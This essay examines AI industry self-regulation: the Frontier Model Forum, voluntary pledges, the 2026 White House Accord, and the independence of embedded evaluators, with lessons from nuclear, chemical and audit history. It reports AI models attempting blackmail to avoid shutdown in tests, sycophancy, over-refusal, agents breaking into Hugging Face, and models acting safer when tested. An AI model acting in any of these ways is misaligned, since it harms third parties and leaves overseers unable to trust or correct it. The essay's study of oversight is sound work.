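The board can order Meta to restore a single photograph, but on general policy it can only recommend changes, to which Meta has to reply. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech, which apply to billions of posts, without giving the board a say. Three months later the board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its usual procedure.

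Meta could let an outside board decide on single posts because each decision has almost no effect on its business. AI developers make some decisions of that size, such as whether to restore a banned user's account, and a similar board could take those over without much difficulty. Whether to release a new model is closer to Meta's choice in January 2025. A developer makes that decision a few times a year, with a large part of its revenue at stake, and a wrong one could do harm that no later ruling can reverse.

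## Joint pledges: the Frontier Model Forum and commitments to governments

A promise puts a developer at less of a disadvantage when other developers make it too, provided each believes the others will keep it. The largest AI companies have made joint promises since 2023, some to each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and some to governments. None of these promises includes a penalty for breaking it.

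### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. One of its aims was to enable independent safety evaluations, according to The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes a board drawn from these six companies.

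To join the Forum, a company has to show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, that it has a record of working on safety, and that it intends to contribute. Charities and universities are unlikely to meet the first condition. Each member has one seat on the board, and most of the six directors work on policy or public affairs. Unlike the Partnership on AI, the Forum has no outside directors who could block what the companies want. It does consult outside experts, for example in its working group on biological risks.

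The Forum is also small. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, about a third of what the Partnership on AI received in 2024. If the members supplied all of the $3 million, they paid an average of $500,000 each.

Most of the Frontier Model Forum's output is advice. Its *Publications* page lists 18 short briefs and five longer technical reports up to the end of July 2026, including one on third-party assessments. Most deal with biological weapons, cyberattacks or the testing of dangerous capabilities. None of the titles mentions discrimination, privacy or labour, so the Forum falls clearly on the safety side of the split between AI safety and AI ethics.

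Some of this work probably makes cooperation easier. A brief from May 2025 describes an emerging consensus on when a model's biological abilities call for further tests or stronger safeguards. Companies that agree on such a threshold can at least tell whether a rival has crossed it. But the annual report mentions no inspections or penalties, so members can ignore the advice. The Forum published a brief on security practices for AI agents on 3 June 2026, and about five weeks later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI may have followed most of the brief, but outsiders can't tell.

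The members went further in March 2025, when they signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards)
- threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon

Companies have good reasons to share the first two. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, and a warning about it gives away little. Sharing capabilities is harder, because rivals learn how far a company has got. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. The Forum's mandate includes sharing information with governments and civil society, but the agreement is between the member companies.

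The Forum also helps to pay for outside research. Its four founding members and several philanthropic donors set up the $12 million AI Safety Fund in late 2023. One grant supported a 322-question test of how well a model can help with practical problems in a virus laboratory, and other safety teams and regulators can now use the test. A separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over, so the developers' association now manages grants for research on the risks of their products.

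### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Both published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or planning attacks. o3 matched or beat Anthropic's models in most of the tests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In artificial scenarios, models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail the person in charge to avoid being shut down.

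OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models also refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of how often models invent facts. OpenAI's models refused far fewer but gave more wrong answers.

A rival is in some ways an ideal evaluator because it understands the technology as well as the developer does, brings tests the developer didn't write, and has every reason to look hard for faults. But it has a commercial interest in what it finds, and it depends on the other company's goodwill for access. WIRED reported that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude that August, accusing OpenAI of breaking the terms of service, though Anthropic said it would keep access open for safety tests.

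The exercise couldn't have stopped a release, because all six models were already available. OpenAI had launched GPT-5, the successor to its tested models, before the results came out. Testing unreleased models would be more useful, but much harder to arrange between companies that are only a few months apart in development.

### Three pledges to governments

Seven companies made eight commitments at the White House in July 2023, and eight more companies signed that September. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four others joined later. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is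 President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out.)

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| Main promise | Test models, secure them and inform the public | Publish a framework for managing severe risks | Four layers of controls and audits |
| Outside testing | Outside experts attack the model to find its faults | Consider outside evaluators' results "as appropriate" | An independent auditor or evaluator checks the company's controls |
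| Deadline | None | February 2025, for the framework | None at first; several agreed in December 2026 |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have signed all three. Amazon and Microsoft signed the first two but not the Accord, and xAI signed the second and third. Alibaba and DeepSeek have signed none, so the pledges do little to reassure an American company worried about Chinese competition.

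The boldest promise is in the Seoul commitments, where companies said they wouldn't develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. But the companies set those thresholds themselves and can change them. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had already signed the Seoul commitments, narrowed its own pledge to pause, and the Seoul text doesn't give any government a way to object.

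In 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and again nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

### Evidence on the 2023 and 2024 promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the answers and settled the rest with their colleagues.

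The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. It also had the least time, since it signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies scored highest, at 92.2%, on marking AI-generated images and audio. Half of them made no models that produce images or audio and mostly got the points automatically, but the other half still averaged 83.9%. Members of the Partnership on AI also cooperated most readily on labelling.

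Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, which can't be right if 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks.) A company might have excellent security and not disclose it, partly to avoid helping thieves. That can't explain the low scores for rewarding outsiders who report faults, because such a scheme needs publicity to attract them. The average there was 34.4%, and half the companies scored zero.

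Companies generally scored badly on outside scrutiny. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They were also the only companies whose testing covered every kind of risk named in the commitments.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other companies. Membership helped companies score on the question about sharing information on risks, but one question out of 30 can explain only about three percentage points of the gap. A more likely explanation is that the large companies that joined the Forum already had safety teams and published more. Wang and colleagues found that earlier signatories also scored higher, and suggested that their businesses already fitted the commitments better.

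The scores can't show whether the pledge changed anything, because nobody scored the same companies before they signed. They also measure what companies publish more than how safely the companies behave. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A high score also didn't guarantee that a company could contain its models. The two highest scorers, OpenAI and Anthropic, both disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The disclosures don't show that these two are the most careless developers, since they run some of the most capable models and other companies may have disclosed less.

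The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because each company had to publish a specific document by a set date. Twelve of the 20 signatories eventually published one. xAI had only a draft by February 2025. It promised a final version within three months but took about six.

The twelve frameworks scored poorly when researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed them in December 2025 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from its rivals would have reached 52%, so known methods could have fixed much of the weakness. Almost none of the companies had put a number on how much risk they would accept.

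These percentages aren't comparable with the White House scores, because Wang and colleagues asked whether companies had kept their often vague promises, while SaferAI asked whether their plans would satisfy a demanding risk manager. Together, the results suggest that companies can keep most of a pledge and still fall well short of good practice. A specific deadline does seem to help, at least with producing documents.

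### The Accord of September 2026

The Accord fits on one page. It begins from the idea that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Each company promises four things:

1. controls that monitor its models during training and use, especially for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and that keep them from getting into computer systems in unintended ways
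2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls as well
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders

The outside auditor checks only whether the company's controls operate as the company intended. A badly designed control could pass if it worked as intended, and the auditor wouldn't have to say whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The auditor reports the findings to the company's own board, and the Accord doesn't require anyone to publish them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. The companies will instead meet to set standards.

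Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it imposes no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Accord's text says it may make sense to turn its steps into law later.

AI Central's blog post *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the signatories were already doing everything in the Accord and had publicly demanded more. It also raises the possibility of regulatory capture, with the signatories writing the future law themselves. The claim that they had demanded more is fair for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had spent September calling for stronger oversight, but less so for Meta, given Zuckerberg's doubts about an industry-wide slowdown. The third promise is new for any company that hadn't planned to let outsiders examine its controls. An agreement that every major American developer would sign was always likely to require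 about as much as the most reluctant of them would accept.

Wang and colleagues had recommended that future pledges be specific, suit each kind of company and allow the public to check them. The Accord as signed meets none of these recommendations very well. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, made the same promises as Anthropic, and no company had to report progress by a set date.

The government has since added some pressure. On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Within two weeks it had told developers to report incidents and warned that it wouldn't tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It has 120 days to produce a report on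 AI's risks and opportunities (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*).

On 3 December the task force met the six companies (with SpaceX representing xAI) and agreed deadlines with them. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that by the end of the year each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance. Whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline is much easier to check than anything in the original Accord.

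The White House announced joint deadlines but didn't describe each company's progress. By October, Anthropic had named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI refers to the Accord when it describes its own outside assessments. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI don't appear to have named an auditor by the time of the meeting, but they still had four weeks before the deadline, so they hadn't broken any promise.

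The signatories also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need for auditing standards, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*. Neither Nvidia nor xAI was on the Forum's board in its last annual report, while Amazon and Microsoft were on the board but haven't signed the Accord. The bigger problem is that the Forum's directors all work for companies that the auditors might examine. If the Forum writes the auditing standards, those companies will be setting the standards for their own audits.

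### What happened in the chemical and nuclear industries

Other dangerous industries have tried to regulate themselves, with mixed results. The American chemical industry adopted a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's main association promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealing with local communities.

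King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared plants whose owners had joined the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical plants, using data on toxic emissions that companies had to report to the government. They found no evidence that the programme made members improve faster, and members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. They concluded that some companies had joined for the reputation without doing the work the programme required, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

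A later study by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that the programme did reduce accidents at members' plants, by more than two-thirds. The two results are compatible because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and kills its own workers, while ordinary pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A voluntary programme can help companies do things that already benefit them, such as AI developers sharing jailbreaks with each other.

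The usual example of success is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American electricity companies founded it in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, regularly inspect and grade each plant, and the companies' chief executives learn how their plants compare. The number of unplanned reactor shutdowns fell sharply over the next two decades, partly because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also became stricter after the accident.

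INPO could put pressure on its members in ways that Responsible Care couldn't. The industry's insurer charged higher premiums to operators with bad INPO grades. Federal law also made every operator contribute to compensation after a serious accident at anyone's plant. And a bad accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them, which is why Rees (1994) called his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

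The regulator mattered as well, because peer pressure seems to have worked much better once everyone had seen that the government could close a reactor. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with too little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and the top executives left.

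Most electricity companies were also regional monopolies at the time, so they could tell others how to avoid a fault without losing customers. Frontier developers compete directly, and a safety method that depends on knowing how a rival trains its models could reveal commercial secrets.

INPO also keeps its inspection reports confidential. Confidentiality encourages plant staff to be frank, and it is tolerable partly because a public regulator does its own inspections and publishes the results. AI companies that copied INPO's confidentiality without a comparable regulator would be asking the public to trust them.

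AI developers already face a little of the pressure that made INPO effective. They share a reputation to some extent, and the FTC is investigating several of them at once. The FTC can also act against companies that deceive customers, so a developer that advertised its compliance with the Accord while ignoring it would risk legal action. But no insurer is known to set a developer's premiums based on the Forum's judgement of its safety, and no law makes Google pay for an accident at OpenAI.

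The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could add sanctions if it closely follows its model, FINRA. FINRA can fine or expel brokerage firms, and a firm that deals with the public generally can't do business without belonging to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, oversees FINRA. The three AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, as Stan notes, but the body they now plan would have no regulator above it.

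## What makes an evaluator independent: the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions and their critics

Evaluators have also written standards, and they want much more from developers than the Accord promises. In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, published the conditions it thinks make an evaluation inside a company credible. Critics reply that the evaluators are too close to the industry.

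### Why a test before release isn't enough

Until 2026, an outside evaluation usually meant that a developer let an evaluator question a nearly finished model for a few days. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with Astra before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit, and then got only four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice.

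More time would help, but it wouldn't solve a problem raised by Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in scheming, where a model secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend while appearing to cooperate. Apollo Research (2026) warns that models can now tell tests from real use and may behave more safely during tests. If a model can also deceive, evaluators might see only good behaviour even if they ran the same tests for another month.

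The records of a model's training may contain better evidence. If a training task gave high scores for cheating, an evaluator can find this in the records even when the finished model behaves perfectly during an evaluation. Apollo Research therefore wants outsiders to examine training as well as the final version. It accepts that a developer understands its own training far better than outsiders can. But investigating scheming takes some skills that building models doesn't, and those skills give a company little advantage over its rivals. If several developers gave it access, a specialist could do this work for all of them and learn from each.

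Tests before release also miss what models do inside the company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a check scheduled just before release would have come too late. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that the danger from internal use depends on things an evaluator can't see by questioning a model, such as which permissions the company's agents have, whether its monitoring system detects bad behaviour, and what staff do when it raises an alarm. To examine these, an evaluator more or less has to work inside the company, as inspectors already do in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

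### The letter of 18 September

Six days after Amodei promised to let evaluators work inside Anthropic, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out five conditions. More than 100 people had signed it by then, and more than 200 had by mid-October. The letter has support from both the safety and the ethics camps, including Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, and Joy Buolamwini, who studies bias in face recognition. Miles Brundage, who resigned from Axon's board in 2022, also signed. Many of the signatories run evaluation organisations and would get more work if developers accepted the letter.

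Under the independence condition, an evaluator should keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce its conflicts of interest. A developer shouldn't own or govern the evaluator, or have "other significant commercial business" with it. The evaluator may take the developer's money as long as the payment doesn't depend on its findings. That rule gives limited protection, because a fixed fee satisfies it even if the evaluator expects to lose the next contract after a critical report.

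Developers should also bring in several evaluators with different expertise and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. This reduces shared blind spots and makes it harder for a company to dismiss an unwelcome finding as one organisation's opinion.

On transparency, the signatories want evaluators to publish their methods, findings, evidence and the terms they worked under, and to speak directly to the developer's board. The developer would have a limited time to remove information, and could do so only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety. The exception for intellectual property is likely to cause the most trouble, because the way a developer scores a training task may be both a trade secret and the main evidence that the task rewarded cheating.

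The letter's protection against retaliation covers lawsuits and funding, and is meant to let evaluators publish unflattering reports. It doesn't cover a developer's employees who talk to evaluators. CNBC (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason for the firings, evaluators will learn less if OpenAI's staff are afraid to speak to them.

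Finally, evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who assess comparable risks for the company, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. They should also be able to talk to relevant staff one to one. The standard is practical because a company can't easily claim that it is impossible to give evaluators access its own staff already have. But a developer with a weak risk team could meet the standard while showing outsiders very little.

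None of the five conditions would let an evaluator stop a release, and the developer would still choose its evaluators. Charnock and colleagues go a little further on what should happen after a warning. They want a named senior employee to answer for the company's response, the company to publish which recommendations it will adopt, and evaluators to take serious unresolved problems to the board. They think some of these problems should eventually go to a government body.

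### AEF-1, Apollo and METR

The Forum's letter cites an earlier standard, AEF-1 (December 2025), as an example of more detailed terms. AEF-1 applies to outside evaluations in general, including ordinary tests before release. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists people from METR, SecureBio and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, among AEF-1's authors, so evaluators helped write the rules they now follow.

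To apply AEF-1, SecureBio says it asks for a version of the model without safety filters, so it can find out what the model could do if someone got around them. It reports which versions it received and for how long, and says so if that wasn't enough. Developers see the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential information, but they can't have a result removed just because it makes them look bad. If SecureBio removes anything, it tells readers whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

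AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it deals with many other problems by requiring disclosure. According to NPR, AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio disclosed that it had four days with Astra, which lets readers trust the results less but didn't get SecureBio any more time.

Apollo tests claims that developers make about their own models. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo will test four such claims at OpenAI, including that training gave a model no incentive to undermine its developers' controls. Apollo examines confidential evidence and says whether it supports the claim. Apollo thinks an outsider could publish only that conclusion and still make the developer's claim more credible, without revealing the developer's secrets.

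When evaluators test claims in this way, everyone knows the question in advance, and a developer that has made a precise public claim will find it hard to explain away a finding that the claim is false. Such a test can also be more demanding than the White House Accord's audit of controls, because a company with working controls could still fail if its training had rewarded the wrong behaviour.

The weakness is that nobody tests the claims a developer doesn't make. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have enough freedom to find problems neither side had anticipated. If Apollo Research published only a conclusion, readers would have to trust it, whereas the Forum, in its letter, asks for the evidence as well. However, Apollo removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from its evaluations of that company, which is stricter than only requiring disclosure.

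METR's proposals of 14 October 2026 for working inside a developer call for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters. These are all close to the letter. METR differs from some other evaluators mainly on money, because it accepts no payment for assessing risks, while SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover its costs. Charnock and colleagues are more specific than METR about timing, and recommend a detailed public report at least every three months.

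### Bargaining over what evaluators can publish

Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people with knowledge of the private talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, because they were worried about trade secrets. By 8 October, according to one of these people, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

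Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports and only redacted confidential information. These answers qualify the story more than they contradict it. Anthropic was still claiming a veto over new evaluators' reports, and a right to redact confidential information can come close to a veto if the company decides what counts as confidential. Reuters saw one existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

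The companies are reasonably concerned that someone who works inside Anthropic and then inside OpenAI will learn things that each would like to know about the other. But the two precautions under discussion would weaken the evaluators. One is to have the developer's employees watch evaluators at work. If that included interviews, none could be private. The other is to stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would make the evaluator more dependent on a single company and deprive it of much of the broad experience that Apollo gives as a reason for using outsiders.

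Charnock and colleagues suggest other safeguards, such as vetting evaluators, limiting what they can take out of the building, and making them wait before they work for a rival. They also suggest supervision, so their proposal doesn't avoid the problem entirely. Limiting what evaluators can take out is probably the least harmful of these safeguards, since an evaluator can still see everything but can't carry it to a competitor.

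Evaluators have little to bargain with. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". METR, which had worked with developers for several years, got employee-like access at Anthropic that October, and Anthropic had no veto over its findings. Newer partners have to accept tighter terms and may get better ones later. A new evaluator therefore has a strong incentive to soften its criticism in its first report, because the company has the most control over that report and it helps decide whether the evaluator can publish freely in future.

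### Who pays

METR, at least, can afford to turn down almost any fee a developer offers. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC. These figures aren't directly comparable, since donors may pay the $71 million over several years, but the sum is large for an organisation with fewer than 50 full-time employees. METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face.

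METR still depends on developers for access to their models and free use of them. METR's *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided these. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR has admitted that receiving these benefits "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Even an evaluator that refuses developers' money needs access to their models to evaluate them.

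Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, directly. The evaluators come from Faculty, a part of Accenture that specialises in AI. Accenture also partners commercially with another part of Anthropic to get large companies to use Anthropic's AI tools. NPR noted that neither company acknowledged the possible conflict of interest in its press release about the evaluation.

The direct payment doesn't break the letter's conditions unless the amount depends on what Faculty finds, and there is no sign that it does. The partnership is a bigger problem, because Accenture stands to gain when more companies adopt Claude, and a finding that Claude is unsafe would hurt that business. This looks like the "other significant commercial business" that the letter rules out. If Faculty counts as a new evaluator, and so needs Anthropic's approval to publish, it doesn't have full editorial control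 either. Anthropic does better on the condition about using several evaluators, since it also works with METR and SecureBio.

Accenture's size and its need to protect its reputation do not guarantee its independence, even if it can do without Anthropic's fee. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen was also large and well known when it approved the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. In 2000, it earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. After the collapse, the United States banned accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. Nobody has shown that Faculty has softened a finding, but such softening is very hard to detect from outside, which is why the ban exists.

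Anthropic has acknowledged part of the problem, saying that it was paying Accenture because the work was urgent and that the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised with CNBC the question of whether an evaluator's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report. A pooled fund could address that concern if the company under evaluation had no say in who got paid.

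### Bak-Coleman's criticism

Nonprofit evaluators have conflicts of interest too. Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that billionaires invest in AI companies and also give to charities that fund the evaluators. Many of these charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI causing human extinction. People also move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, then ran an AI programme at a charity, and now runs Guidelight, a Forum member.

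Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the bodies that oversee oil companies. He also applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. He thinks the network of shared donors and staff fails it.

Shared donors are more likely to lead evaluators to study the same dangers than to bias their findings. This group gives a lot of attention to scheming and biological weapons and less to discrimination, which is a good reason to include other kinds of organisation, as the Forum's letter recommends. Shared donors don't show that any particular finding is wrong, and the direction of any bias isn't obvious. A donor with shares in Anthropic might prefer a reassuring report, while one who fears extinction might prefer an alarming one.

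People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. They don't seem to have published a fuller reply. On 3 December, Bak-Coleman (2026) reviewed AEF-1 in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* and found several gaps.

The clearest gap concerns past and prospective jobs. AEF-1's employment question covers only people who "simultaneously" work on an evaluation and for the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who left the developer a month ago, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months. In one case Bak-Coleman cites, a METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during an assessment of Anthropic. In another, Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and then worked on a report that covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention his old job.

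Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures about the evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic, so METR appears to have told readers more than the checklist required. The gap matters because a careless or dishonest evaluator could have said nothing and still followed that part of AEF-1. Adding past employment and current job offers to the question would easily close it.

AEF-1 doesn't expressly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator, either. In 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models and is now evaluating OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. A rival's influence would tend to make a report harsh for commercial reasons, which would mislead the public. OpenAI could also use Anthropic's investment to dismiss a correct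 finding.

Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 is too relaxed about family and friends, allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. There is some evidence for his last point in a report on the attack on Hugging Face by METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. They said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Reuters reports that this worry influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, though they stood by their findings. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but the prospect of losing access still affected a published report, without any payment being involved.

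The rules can only be so strict. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that checks whether systems are safe, told NPR that qualified people will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. A ban on everyone who has ever worked for a developer would exclude many people who understand how models are trained. Bloomfield's point justifies hiring these people, but not letting them assess a company they have just left or hope to join.

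An evaluator with no ties to the industry can still lack independence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as a property of the whole arrangement, including who controls the models, computing power, data and money. Its example is Kenya, which got its access through an international exercise to test AI agents. Nothing public shows how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. An evaluator in that position may be unable to repeat a test or follow up a worrying result.

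### The experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat required its most polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, that tested a different arrangement.

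The experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a new system, and the others carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

- auditors went to factories at random, so factories couldn't choose them
- a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee
- other engineers measured the pollution again at a random selection of the factories
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate

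Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories were breaking the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually were. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing numbers to satisfy the regulator. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions.

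This is strong evidence that auditors tend to please whoever hires and pays them. It doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. A pool that paid AI evaluators without checking their work might achieve much less.

Checking evaluators' work would be harder in AI. An engineer can check a chimney reading with a second instrument, but no instrument measures whether a model is scheming. Some results are easy to check, such as a model's score on a set of questions about viruses or whether an agent can get past a particular security control. A second evaluator could repeat those tests on a random sample of models. Judgements about a model's hidden aims would need something closer to a second opinion, and two experts could honestly disagree.

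Random assignment would be difficult too. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and auditors who could do roughly the same job at any of them. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, says there are only a few dozen AI evaluation organisations in the world. A biology specialist also can't replace an expert on scheming, and an embedded evaluator needs time to learn how a company works. An assignment system could still choose at random among the two or three organisations qualified for each subject, and keep the same one in place for a year or two.

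Central payment would be the simplest part to copy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pool that AI companies would pay into, modelled on TÜV, the German inspection bodies. Who runs the pool would matter a great deal. If the Frontier Model Forum, which already manages the AI Safety Fund, also managed the money for evaluations, developers would again be choosing who examined them, but as a group.

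Money is also less important in AI than it was in Gujarat. Even METR depends on developers for access, so a central pool would have to guarantee access as well as payment. The law in Gujarat required the audits, so a factory couldn't avoid one by objecting to its assigned auditor. A developer in a voluntary pool could leave if it didn't want the evaluator it drew.

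## Anthropic and METR: from reviewing reports to working inside the company

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to far more of its internal data than ever before. Two years earlier, METR had been warning people not to think of it as an auditor of AI companies.

### Early work without formal access

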